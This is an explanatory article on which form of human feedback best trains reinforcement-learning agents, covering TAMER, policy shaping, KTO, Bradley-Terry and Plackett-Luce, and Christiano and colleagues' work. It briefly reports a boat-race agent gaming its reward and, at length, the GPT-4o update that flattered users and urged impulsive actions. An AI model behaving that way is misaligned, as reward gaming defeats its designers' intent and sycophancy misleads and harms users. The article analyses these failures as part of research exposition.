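# Which form of human feedback trains reinforcement-learning agents best: good-or-bad signals, rankings, graded scales or judgements of state value

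## How an agent learns from a person, and the four ways of asking

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (a game, a simulated body, a real robot, a conversation), receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Normally an engineer writes the rule that turns behaviour into rewards. This is easy enough for chess, but nobody knows how to write such a rule for tidying a kitchen, and even a rule that looks sensible can reward the wrong behaviour. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes an agent in a boat race that earned the most reward by hitting special targets along the track instead of heading for the finish.

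Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces an engineer's reward rule with feedback from a person. This person, the teacher, watches what the agent does and answers questions about it, and the agent infers its goal from the answers. Chatbots are the best-known products of this training, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also lists image generators, game players, simulated bodies and robots.

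The teacher can call an attempt good or bad, rank several attempts, score them on a scale, or judge how promising the situation is at a single moment. Each of these four feedback formats has advocates, and the experiments that compare them do not agree on which is best. The disagreement is partly about people and partly about mathematics, and the mathematical part needs a few definitions.

### The basic terms, with a robot arm

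Suppose a robot arm has to press a button on a small box. To make the arithmetic possible, suppose also that there is a reward rule under which the arm loses 1 point every second and gains 12 points when the button goes down. The attempt ends when the button goes down or the box falls off the table.

A *state* is the situation at one moment, here the positions of the arm and the box. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as pushing down or swinging sideways. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. For example, when the gripper is right above the button, the current policy might push down with probability 0.8 and swing sideways with probability 0.2. The *reward* is the number the agent receives for a single step, which here lasts one second. It is −1 + 12 = 11 if the step ends with the button down, and −1 otherwise.

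The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an attempt, and later rewards usually count for less by a discount factor γ:

$$\text{return} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

If the arm moves over the button in the first second and presses it in the next, the rewards are −1 and 11. With γ = 0.9 the return is −1 + 0.9 × 11 = 8.9. With no discount (γ = 1), as in the rest of the example, it is 10.

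When the gripper is above the button, the arm can push down and collect 11 from there, or swing sideways, knock the box off the table and collect −1. Under its policy, the arm pushes down eight times in ten, so the *state value* is 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × (−1) = 8.6. Kaufmann and colleagues and Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, both define state value as the return to expect from a state if the agent follows a given policy from there. The value depends on the policy as well as the state. If the arm never swung sideways, the value of the same state would be 11.

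The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average in that state. Subtract the state value V from the expected return Q of taking the action and then carrying on with the policy:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Pushing down has an advantage of 11 − 8.6 = 2.4. Swinging sideways has an advantage of −1 − 8.6 = −9.6.

The same action can score well on one of these quantities and badly on another, which matters once a person supplies the signal. Moving the gripper over the button earns a reward of −1, because a second has passed and nothing has happened yet, but any sensible teacher would still call it a good move. Researchers disagree about whether an algorithm should treat her "good" as a reward, a value or an advantage.

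### Two routes from an answer to a better policy

The short route uses the teacher's signal to change the policy immediately, while she watches, without a reward function. One of the simplest rules that Najar and Chetouani describe gives every action in a state a weight and makes its probability proportional to e raised to that weight. After each action, the agent adds the teacher's signal, +1 or −1, times a small learning rate to that action's weight. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and "push down" and "swing sideways" both start at weight 0, so each has probability 0.5. If the arm pushes down and the teacher says "good", the weight of pushing down rises to 0.5 and its probability to 1.65 / (1.65 + 1), about 0.62. If the arm later swings sideways and the teacher says "bad", the probability of pushing down rises to about 0.73.

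This is quick and takes little effort, but the teacher has to be there all the time. Her reaction also comes a little after the action that caused it, so the algorithm has to estimate which action she meant. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people find it hard to give consistent numerical rewards at every step.

The longer route uses a *reward model*, a function that predicts reward for behaviour the teacher has not judged. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the procedure as a loop. The agent acts and stores recordings. The program picks some of these, often short stretches called segments, and asks the teacher about them. It then fits the reward model to all her answers so far. If she gave scores, the model can learn to predict them. For comparisons, the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two segments' predicted returns into the probability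 that she prefers one to the other. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the policy on the predicted rewards, and the improved agent produces new recordings for the next round.

A reward model lets the agent practise for hours on a few minutes of answers, without the teacher present. Engineers can also test the model on its own before they train an agent on it. But the program keeps refitting the reward model, so the agent's goal changes as it learns. And a model that predicts the teacher's comparisons well may still be a poor one to train on, because it is fitted to predict her answers, not to produce good policies. Comparisons, like step-by-step praise, can train a policy directly, without a reward model. This was rare for a long time, but Kaufmann and colleagues report a revival in work on language models.

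The format of the feedback and the way the agent learns from it are separate choices. An experimenter can use good-or-bad labels to train a reward model or to update the agent directly. But researchers tend to test each format with the algorithm developed alongside it, so a comparison of formats is often also a comparison of algorithms.

### Four attempts at the button

Let the arm make four attempts. The teacher sees the recordings and not the returns.

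| Attempt | What happens | True return | Good or bad (cut at 5) | Rank | Score, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Moves over the button and presses it, 2 seconds | 10 | good | 1 | 9 |
| B | Hesitates, then presses, 4 seconds | 8 | good | 2 | 8 |
| C | Misses twice, then presses, 9 seconds | 3 | bad | 3 | 4 |
| D | Moves over the button, then knocks the box off the table, 2 seconds | −2 | bad | 4 | 1 |

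**Binary feedback** labels a single action, segment or response as good or bad. In the table, the teacher calls an attempt good if its return is above 5. A and B therefore get the same label, although A is twice as fast. C and D also get the same label, although C is a clumsy success and D wrecks the set-up. The teacher chooses the threshold, and the agent can't see it. A teacher who is happy with any press would have called C good.

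**A comparison** states which of two items is better, and **a ranking** orders three or more. Ranking the four attempts settles six comparisons and breaks both of the ties that the labels left. But a ranking doesn't show the distance between attempts. B scores 2 points less than A, and C scores 5 less than B, yet each is a drop of one place. A ranking also has no zero point, so the agent learns which attempt was best but not whether any of them was good enough. Four attempts with returns of 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 9.7 would be ranked in the same order, and four that all ended with the box on the floor could be too.

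**A graded scale** has more than two levels. A teacher who converted the returns to scores linearly would give 10, 8.3, 4.2 and 0. The table shows scores a person might plausibly give, which avoid both ends of the scale. They preserve the order and correctly make the step from B to C bigger than the step from A to B, but they make the step from C to D smaller than the step from B to C (3 points against 4), when the true gaps are equal. The agent also can't tell from the scores how much return one point represents, or whether the teacher would give a 7 on Friday to something she gives an 8 today. A scale can also apply to the gap between two items: A is slightly better than B, B is much better than C. This version restores information about the distances but doesn't provide a zero point.

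Kaufmann and colleagues observe that judging a single item gives the teacher no fixed reference, so the teacher has to stay consistent from one judgement to the next. Comparing two items provides a reference, but the items have to be comparable. The formats agree in the table because all its columns were calculated from one set of returns, but people's answers are less consistent across formats. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work by Bansal and others in which the preferences implied by people's ratings disagreed significantly with their rankings.

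**A state-value judgement** is the teacher's estimate of how promising a situation is, whatever the agent did to reach it. Suppose we pause attempt D after one second, when the gripper is right above the button, and the teacher says "very likely to succeed from here". She is right, since the state value is 8.6 and the policy presses the button from there four times in five. D turned out to be the worst attempt, but A, the best one, passed through exactly the same state after one second and would have drawn the same answer. So the agent can't learn from her judgement whether pushing down is better than swinging sideways. To learn that, it needs judgements of the states that follow (button down, box on the floor) and some knowledge of which action leads to which. The right value also depends on how well the teacher assumes the arm will act from there. It is 8.6 for this arm as it now behaves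 and 11 for a competent arm.

### Kinds of answer, and things to judge

Labels, rankings and scores are different kinds of answer, while a state-value judgement is defined by what the teacher looks at. Any kind of answer can be combined with any choice of what to look at. The teacher could label the frozen moment above ("good position"), rank it among several others, or score it out of ten. The answer "very likely" is already a mark on a rough verbal scale.

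*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and identifies nine dimensions of feedback, three of which apply directly to the robot arm. The first is whether the teacher judges an item alone or against another. The second is how many answers she can choose from: two, a finite number, or a continuous range. The third is how much behaviour she judges at a time, from a single state through segments and whole episodes to the agent's behaviour in general. The other six include whether the teacher volunteers feedback or waits for a question, and whether her feedback is the agent's only source of reward.

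Their scheme also clarifies the term "binary", which covers both a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating and a pairwise comparison because each has two possible answers. But the rating concerns one item and the comparison concerns two, and the agent needs different mathematics to learn from each.

Kaufmann and colleagues describe feedback by six attributes and sort it into classes. Good-or-bad labels fall under *critique*, while comparisons and rankings form their own class. A score for one attempt also fits the definition of critique, since it is an explicit judgement of a single item. State value fits badly in both schemes. Even at their finest level of detail, both put single states in the same category as pairs of a state and an action, so they don't separate "this is a promising position" from "that was a good move". For the arm above the button, those two judgements would be 8.6 and −9.6.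 The closest type to state value in Kaufmann and colleagues' list is inter-temporal feedback, where the teacher watches one recording and draws a curve of how well it is going, or marks where the agent makes progress or slips back.

The two 2021 surveys focus more on how the learner uses a person's answer. Najar and Chetouani count numbers between −1 and 1, two-valued signals, praise without blame and preferences between recordings as evaluative feedback. They then ask whether the signal enters the learner through the reward function, the value function, the policy or only the choice of the next action. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, who cover work from 2010 to 2019, ask much the same question and find too few studies in which feedback acts on the value function to compare that approach with the others. The studies they list there all start from demonstrations, in which a person performs the task,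 and none used a teacher's judgement of how promising a state was.

### What "trains best" can mean

A format that wins an experiment may have won on how fast the agent learns per answer, how fast the agent learns per minute of the teacher's time, how well the agent finally performs, or how little the teacher tires. Formats can rank differently on these measures, even for the robot arm.

The four recordings last 2, 4, 9 and 2 seconds, so a teacher who labels each one spends 17 seconds watching. If the program shows her all six pairs, every recording comes up three times and she watches for 51 seconds. That is 4.25 seconds per label and 8.5 seconds per comparison. An experimenter who allows the same number of answers for each format hides this difference, and one who allows the same number of minutes gets half as many comparisons as labels. Ranking all four at one sitting takes less time than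 comparing every pair, if she can remember all four. Judging a frozen frame takes only a glance. The calculation also changes for text, because much of the time goes into reading the background to a question, and a teacher who judges several responses to that question reads the background once.

Good-or-bad labels can limit the arm's final performance. With the cut at 5, they stop helping once the arm reliably presses the button within four seconds, because every attempt is then labelled good. Unless the teacher raises her standard, the labels won't train the arm to get down to two seconds. A ranking would still put the faster attempts on top. But a project may use up the teacher's time long before the arm performs that well. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, published work has used anything from tens of labels to millions.

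The effort of giving feedback includes more than time. Metz and colleagues count the mental load and knowledge a task demands as part of ease, one of their seven qualities of good feedback. Another is informativeness, meaning how much an answer contributes to updating the model. The easy answer may not be the informative one. Efficiency can also conflict with the teacher's experience. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that studies found it more efficient to treat good-or-bad signals as information about the policy than as rewards, but a user study found that people had a poor experience when teaching this way.

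Many experiments leave out human effort because they replace the person with a *simulated teacher*, a program that answers from a known reward function, often with some errors added. The good-or-bad column in the table is what such a program would output. Simulated teachers make experiments cheap and let researchers measure performance exactly, but Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that their results can differ from those with real teachers.

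None of the four surveys identifies a best format overall among labels, rankings, scores and state values. Kaufmann and colleagues think the right format can depend on the task, the teacher and the learner, and can change during training. They lean towards comparisons over ratings because they consider comparisons easier and more consistent, but they concede that a comparison carries little information. Metz and colleagues list the qualities that make feedback good but do not rank the formats.

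The other two surveys do favour particular methods, but neither picks one of the four formats. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi judge guidance the most effective option overall, both for performance and for the user. They use "guidance" to mean steering the agent's exploration, for instance by pointing at an object it should go to. This tells the agent what to do next instead of judging what it has done, so it is an alternative to all four formats and doesn't help choose between them. It also requires a model of the environment, which an engineer may not have. Najar and Chetouani compare ways of using a signal. They find that methods which apply the teacher's signal to the policy generally do better than methods which add it to the reward or value function. For good-or-bad labels in particular, this means that the same teacher giving the same answers can seem good or poor depending on the algorithm.

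## The case for good-or-bad signals

Good-or-bad labels are easy to give. The teacher watches the agent and presses one key when she likes what it does and another when she doesn't. Advocates argue that anyone who can recognise a good move can do this, even if she can't program or perform the task herself. Teachers also mean roughly the same thing by a thumbs-up, whereas one person's 7 may be another's 5. The teacher can press a key while the agent acts, so nobody has to cut up recordings and arrange them into questions. A company can also put two buttons under every chatbot reply and collect large numbers of labels from ordinary users.

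A label also has the zero point that a ranking lacks: a teacher who watches four failures can press "bad" four times.

### TAMER: predicting what the teacher will approve of

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a method called TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Ordinary reward can arrive long after the actions that earned it, so the agent has to work out which past actions deserve the credit. A person watching has already done most of that work, because she judges an action by where it is likely to lead. She would praise the robot arm for moving over the button before it has pressed anything. A TAMER agent therefore picks the action she is most likely to approve of now, without adding up future signals.

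The agent first has to decide which action a signal was about. One of Knox and Stone's test tasks was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car rocks back and forth between two hills until it can reach the top of one. Each action lasts about 0.15 seconds, which is too short for a person to react to each one separately. Knox and Stone assumed that a teacher takes between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds to react, with every delay in that range equally likely. Each action gets credit equal to the probability that the teacher was reacting to it. If the teacher presses a key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each.

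The agent keeps a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the feedback she would give to action a in state s. It averages the predictions for the recent actions, weighted by their credit, and subtracts the result from her signal to get the error. If the average is 0.2 and she pressed "good", which counts as 1, the error is 0.8. If every action has its own entry in the model and the learning rate is 0.5, the entries for the three recent actions rise by 0.5 × 0.8 × credit, which is 0.10, 0.15 and 0.15. When she presses nothing, the agent leaves the model unchanged, since she may have looked away or left.

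Then the agent takes the action with the highest prediction, never one at random. "Bad" signals lower the prediction for a poor action until it falls below that of another action, which the agent then tries. Knox and Stone concede that this is not enough when the teacher doesn't know of a better action.

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. One conventional learner needed about 120 games to reach 50. But after thousands of games, the best conventional methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game. In Mountain Car, TAMER agents trained by nineteen teachers led a well-tuned conventional learner for about five episodes before the conventional learner caught up. The four teachers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen, as advocates would hope, though four is a small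 sample.

In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced TAMER's simple model with a neural network so that the agent could learn the Atari game Bowling from the images on the screen. Before the teaching began, they trained part of the network to compress those images into 100 numbers, which left much less to learn from people. They also stored every signal and trained on them repeatedly, because a teacher pressed a key only about once in 25 time steps. Nine people each practised for ten minutes and then taught a new agent for fifteen, typically with around 1,000 signals. On average, the agents overtook their teachers' scores after seven minutes, and six of the nine ended up playing better than their teachers. The original TAMER, with nine human teachers and the same images, learned nothing useful in the same time.

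The Bowling teachers waited to see how many pins fell, so their signals came two to four seconds after the throw. Warnell and colleagues got better results when they assumed delays of up to four seconds than when they used the shorter delays from earlier TAMER work. An experimenter who assumes the wrong delay will match the teacher's signals to the wrong moves, even if the teacher judges well.

Teachers seem to need some practice even with two buttons, though not much. Knox and Stone planned about ten minutes of practice for their Tetris teachers before fifteen minutes of training. In *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Knox, Taylor and Stone had 16 undergraduates teach two simple control tasks, once by pressing reward and punishment keys and once by steering the agent themselves. Steering worked better overall. The gap nearly vanished when the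 researchers compared only the method that each student used second, though the groups were small and uneven. They described the feedback interface as "simple but alien", because students have played video games but have never rewarded an agent for balancing a pole on a cart.

A bigger limitation is that these experiments compare TAMER only with agents that learn alone or from demonstrations. None of them asked other teachers to train an agent on the same task using rankings or scores. The experiments show that a person can train an agent quickly with two keys, but they don't show that two keys are a better choice than rankings.

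### Policy shaping: counting votes for an action

TAMER treats the teacher's signal as a number to predict. *Policy Shaping*, a 2013 paper by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, proposed treating it as evidence of whether an action is right in a given state. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that the teacher knows whether the action is right but that her label is correct only with probability C.

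Suppose an action has received some "right" labels and some "wrong" ones. If the action really is right, each "right" label had probability C and each "wrong" label had probability 1 − C. If the action is wrong, the two probabilities change places. Starting from even odds, every "right" label therefore multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), and every "wrong" label divides them by the same amount. Only the difference D between the two counts matters, and the probability that the action is right is

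$$\frac{C^{D}}{C^{D}+(1-C)^{D}}$$

With C = 0.8, each label multiplies or divides the odds by 4. Three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones give 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 0.98. A less reliable teacher needs many more labels to get there:

| "Right" minus "wrong" (D) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher correct 80% of the time | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Teacher correct 55% of the time | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

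The agent also learns from the game's own reward, which gives it a second set of probabilities for the actions. Advise multiplies the two sets and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the robot arm has only two actions above the button, and its own experience gives "push down" a probability of 0.3. If the labels give it 0.98, the combined probability is about 0.96. The arm follows the teacher because three net labels are strong evidence and its own experience is still weak evidence. As that experience grows, it can count for more, and nobody has to decide how many points of reward a "right" is worth.

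All the results in *Policy Shaping* come from a simulated teacher. For the main tests, on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, Griffith and colleagues had a person mark the best action in every state beforehand. A program then used these marks to give labels as often and as accurately as the researchers chose. They scored each method by its gain over an agent without feedback, as a share of the maximum possible reward. When the program labelled every action correctly, Advise gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while converting the same labels into extra reward gained 0.54 and 0.11. When the program labelled half the actions and got one label in five wrong, Advise still gained the most of the four methods in Frogger (0.22). In Pac-Man it gained 0.13, less than the 0.25 gained by a method that used the labels as a bonus when choosing actions.

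Advise needs an estimate of C. When the true value was 0.8 but the agent assumed 0.55, the labels hardly helped. Assuming a value of 1 sped up learning in both games, but Griffith and colleagues warn against relying on this. Under the formula, an agent that assumes C = 1 becomes certain that an action is right after a single "right" label, even a mistaken one. The researchers' program also attached each label immediately to the action it judged, so these tests did not include the delay that TAMER had to handle. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz used a neural network to extend the idea to larger problems, again testing it in simulation.

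### KTO: single labels for language models

Language models are often trained on stored questions and answers, rather than by people watching them act as the Bowling teachers watched their agents. One popular method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), needs a pair of answers to each question, one that somebody preferred and one that they liked less. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only single answers, each labelled "desirable" or "undesirable". It is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people experience outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

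KTO compares the model in training, π_θ, with a frozen copy of the starting model, π_ref. For a question x and an answer y, the quantity

$$r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

measures how much more likely the answer has become. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers that the current model itself produces. (Drawing fresh answers is slow, so in practice the program estimates z₀ by matching questions with answers to other questions.) In the short form that *SLIME* (2026) gives, the loss for one example is

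$$\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\bigr) & \text{if the answer is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0)) & \text{if it is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β sets how soon it flattens out, and the two λs weight the desirable and undesirable examples. If an answer is now ten times as likely as at the start, r is about 2.3. With z₀ = 0.3, β = 0.1 and both λs equal to 1, the logistic term is σ(0.2), or about 0.55. The loss is then about 0.45 if the answer was desirable and 0.55 if it was undesirable. Training reduces the loss, so it raises r for desirable answers and lowers it for undesirable ones.

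A model that makes desirable answers likelier in some blunt way gains little, because the reference point z₀ also rises and r − z₀ stays about the same. To make progress, the model has to learn what distinguishes the desirable answers. Because σ is flat at both ends, an example far from the reference point has almost no influence on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this protects the model from wrongly labelled answers, but they acknowledge it may also discard difficult examples that the model needs.

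In their 2024 experiments, KTO did as well as DPO or better. They trained Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and GPT-4 judged the answers. Without any other fine-tuning first, KTO beat DPO at all three sizes, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion. They found no significant difference with Pythia, another family of models. The largest gap came from a model based on Mistral-7B, which scored 53.5 on the mathematics test GSM8K after KTO and 40.0 after DPO. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 58.6 after KTO and 58.2 after DPO.

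The public datasets in these experiments contained pairs of answers, so Ethayarajh and colleagues labelled the preferred answer in each pair desirable and the other undesirable. To check whether KTO still benefited from the pairing, they kept only one answer per question, which halved the data, and the GSM8K score was still 50.0. In another test they discarded 90% of the desirable answers and raised λ_D to compensate, and KTO still beat DPO. This is good evidence that a model can learn without pairs, but not that people's good-or-bad labels are as informative as their comparisons, because nobody was asked to label an answer good or bad. Someone who preferred one answer to another may have thought both were poor, or both excellent.

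Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that when people contradict each other, DPO can end up favouring the answer that the minority preferred, while a KTO update moves towards the majority's. This problem with DPO is rarer than it sounds, because their own condition requires that, with a 60–40 split and β = 0.1, the starting model already assigns the minority's answer more than 57 times the probability of the majority's.

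Later tests suggest that good-or-bad signals roughly match rankings rather than beat them. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), KTO and DPO trained on the same pool of candidate programs, with labels that came from running the code. In the runs that allow a direct comparison, their results on seven measures never differed by more than 0.012, and KTO was slightly ahead on five. Code tests usually give more consistent labels than people do, so this study too compares the algorithms rather than the kinds of feedback people give. For image generators, *Dual Caption Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a method trained on pairs beat a like-or-dislike version of KTO on all five benchmarks. The margins were mostly small, and the winning method also used different captions for the preferred and rejected images, so the result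 can't be attributed to the pairs alone. The two approaches may also be mathematically closer than they appear. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a successor to KTO, called BCO, that implicitly minimises the DPO loss by training the model to sort good answers from bad.

### Degree, the moving cut and the teacher who stops

Several good-or-bad labels together can convey degree, which answers part of the standard objection that a single label hides it, as happened with the robot arm's two-second and four-second presses. Knox, Taylor and Stone told their students that faster pressing would count as stronger reward, so their two keys were not strictly binary. Similarly, if nine users in ten like one answer and six in ten like another, a model fitted to the labels will predict 0.9 for the first and 0.6 for the second. But combining users' labels this way only works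 where people disagree or waver, so it does not help with one consistent teacher who has a fixed standard.

The teacher's standard may change. Knox and Stone expected teachers to demand more as the agent improves, although they hadn't tested this. A rising standard would keep new labels useful but make old ones misleading, and the algorithms differ in how well they handle this. The original TAMER uses each signal once, so newer signals gradually override older ones. Deep TAMER stores every signal from the session and keeps training on all of them. Advise gives old and new labels equal weight when it adds them up, so a clumsy move that earned five "right" labels early on needs five "wrong" ones to return to even odds. Griffith and colleagues suspect a fixed C won't be good enough for real people and suggest estimating it during training.

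Most of Knox and Stone's Tetris teachers had given up by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent any better. From then on, most of the agents played with a frozen policy, far below what conventional methods reach with enough games. This fits the worry that labels stop being informative once most moves are good. But the evidence is ambiguous, because TAMER's simple model may have reached its limit and the teachers may have been right to stop. The result also has as much to do with who initiates the feedback as with its format. These teachers volunteered their signals. A program that asked "good or bad?" about selected moves could have kept them going, and one that relied on volunteered rankings might have lost them just as early.

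### Thumbs from ChatGPT users

Ordinary users can easily supply good-or-bad labels, and OpenAI used such labels in an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It released the update in late April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update included an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The company still thought this signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it said that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the added signal had probably made the model's sycophancy worse.

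The update that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company published no experiment that removes one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the feedback contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because he didn't think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong. His remarks are collected in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

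Binary feedback does not seem to be the main cause of this failure. Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model with a small number of users. The measures included side-by-side comparisons, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and usage, and the overall result was favourable. OpenAI didn't publish the comparison results separately, so they may have differed from the overall result, but it mentions no warning from them. A user who enjoys flattery will presumably choose the flattering answer from a pair as readily as she will give it a thumbs-up.

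Some expert testers did say that the model felt slightly off. Their job was to judge how it behaved across many conversations, whereas a user reacts only to the reply in front of her. This fits OpenAI's first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A rating from 0 to 10, given at the same moment by the same users, would have had the same flaw.

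The format was still part of the problem. A thumbs-up for a correct answer is the same signal as one for a pleasant answer, and the user can't add "kind, but wrong". Two buttons are also so easy to put in a product that a company can gather many labels without instructing anyone or choosing whom to ask. Advocates count this convenience as an advantage, but here it made it easy to train on what users enjoyed. Trained raters with the same two buttons and a written standard for "good" might well have marked the flattery down.

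## The case for comparisons and rankings

To label attempts good or bad, a teacher has to decide where "good" begins and stick to that decision, whereas comparing two attempts only requires saying which is better. Advocates of comparisons argue that people find this easier than putting a number on either attempt, and that teachers don't have to share a scale. Suppose one teacher scores attempts A and B from the robot-arm table 9 and 8, and a stricter one scores them 6 and 3. Both teachers rank A above B, so a program can pool their comparisons without working out how strict each of them is.

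In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues say they asked people for comparisons mainly because consistent comparisons were much easier to get than consistent scores, especially for simulated robots. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), scoring also takes more mental effort, and scores vary more between people and can depend on the order in which people see the examples. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) says more cautiously that comparisons are popular because researchers assume people find them easier.

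In a comparison, the evaluator also has another attempt to judge against. Kaufmann and colleagues add that someone who judges a single attempt usually measures it against how the agent normally behaves. That standard changes as the agent improves.

### From a choice to a score: the Bradley-Terry model

A reinforcement-learning algorithm needs numbers, and a comparison is only a choice. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the two. Give every item a positive strength *w*, and suppose that the teacher picks item *i* over item *j* with probability

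$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}$$

An item three times as strong as its rival then wins three times in four. Strengths have to be positive, but a neural network can output any number, so we write each strength as e raised to a score *r*. Dividing top and bottom by the winner's strength gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

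where σ is the same logistic function as in KTO. An item with score 2 beats one with score 1 with probability 0.73, and beats one with score 0 with probability 0.88. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because only the difference matters.

The items are usually segments, and a segment's score is the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts for its steps. To fit the model, the program looks for predictions that make the teacher's actual answers likely. The loss for one answer is

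$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$$

If the rater prefers the item with score 2 to the one with score 1, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If she prefers the other one, it is 1.31. Each update raises the preferred item's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave to her choice. That quantity is 0.27 if she prefers the higher-scored item and 0.73 if she prefers the lower-scored one.

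A single comparison of two-second clips doesn't show which moment decided the person's choice. Over many comparisons, the reward model predicts higher rewards for steps that keep appearing in the preferred clips. This can fail when there are few comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work by Tien and others in which reward models trained on comparisons credited irrelevant features.

### Longer rankings: the Plackett-Luce model

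The Plackett-Luce model extends this to rankings of three or more items. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the teacher picks the best of all K items, sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and so on. Each item's chance of being the next pick is proportional to e raised to its score, so the probability of a whole ranking is a product:

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

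If three items have scores 2, 1 and 0, the best one comes first with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), which is 0.67. The middle one then beats the worst with probability 0.73. The correct order therefore has probability 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49. It is still the most likely of the six possible orders, and the reverse order has probability 0.02. With two items the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, and the loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability.

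Many programs break the ranking into pairs and fit those with the Bradley-Terry loss instead of using this formula. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes this as common practice for language models. A ranking of K items contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four items yield six pairs and ten items yield 45.

The six pairs from a ranking of four attempts carry less information than six independent comparisons, because some pairs follow from others. If the teacher puts A above B and B above C, A must be above C. Six independent comparisons could come out in 64 ways, but four attempts have only 24 possible orders. The other 40 combinations contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A single mistake can also affect several pairs. If the teacher misreads the recording of attempt D and ranks it first instead of last, three of the six pairs are wrong. Treating the six pairs as independent evidence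 will therefore make a program overconfident about the teacher's preferences.

### Christiano and colleagues: 700 comparisons for a robot, 5,500 for a game

Researchers had trained agents from comparisons since at least 2011. The modern method began with Christiano and colleagues, who made comparisons practical for deep neural networks. These networks need far more experience than a person could watch, but the human teachers in that work judged less than 1% of the agents' experience.

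The program followed the usual cycle of acting, collecting feedback and refitting, with clips of one to two seconds. It kept several reward models and selected the pairs of clips on which their predictions differed most. A contractor watched each pair and chose one clip, rated them equal, or said they could not be compared, typically in three to five seconds.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten was random. Under the plain Bradley-Terry loss, if a contractor presses the wrong key on a pair whose scores differ by 10, the loss is about 10, and that one mistake can distort the model. Assuming some answers are random keeps the probability of any answer from falling below 0.05, so the loss can't exceed 3.

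On eight simulated control tasks, mostly robots learning to move, agents trained on 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games the contractors gave 5,500 comparisons per game, and the results varied more. In Q*bert, where short clips can be confusing, the agent never got past the first level. In the driving game Enduro, the agent outscored a standard learner that had the true reward, because the contractors favoured any progress towards overtaking. Their choices seem to have reflected the reward a clip was likely to lead to as well as the reward already earned. All the results with human teachers come from one run per task, and on two control tasks the teacher was one of the researchers.

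In the best-known result, one of the researchers taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Nobody had written a reward function for the task.

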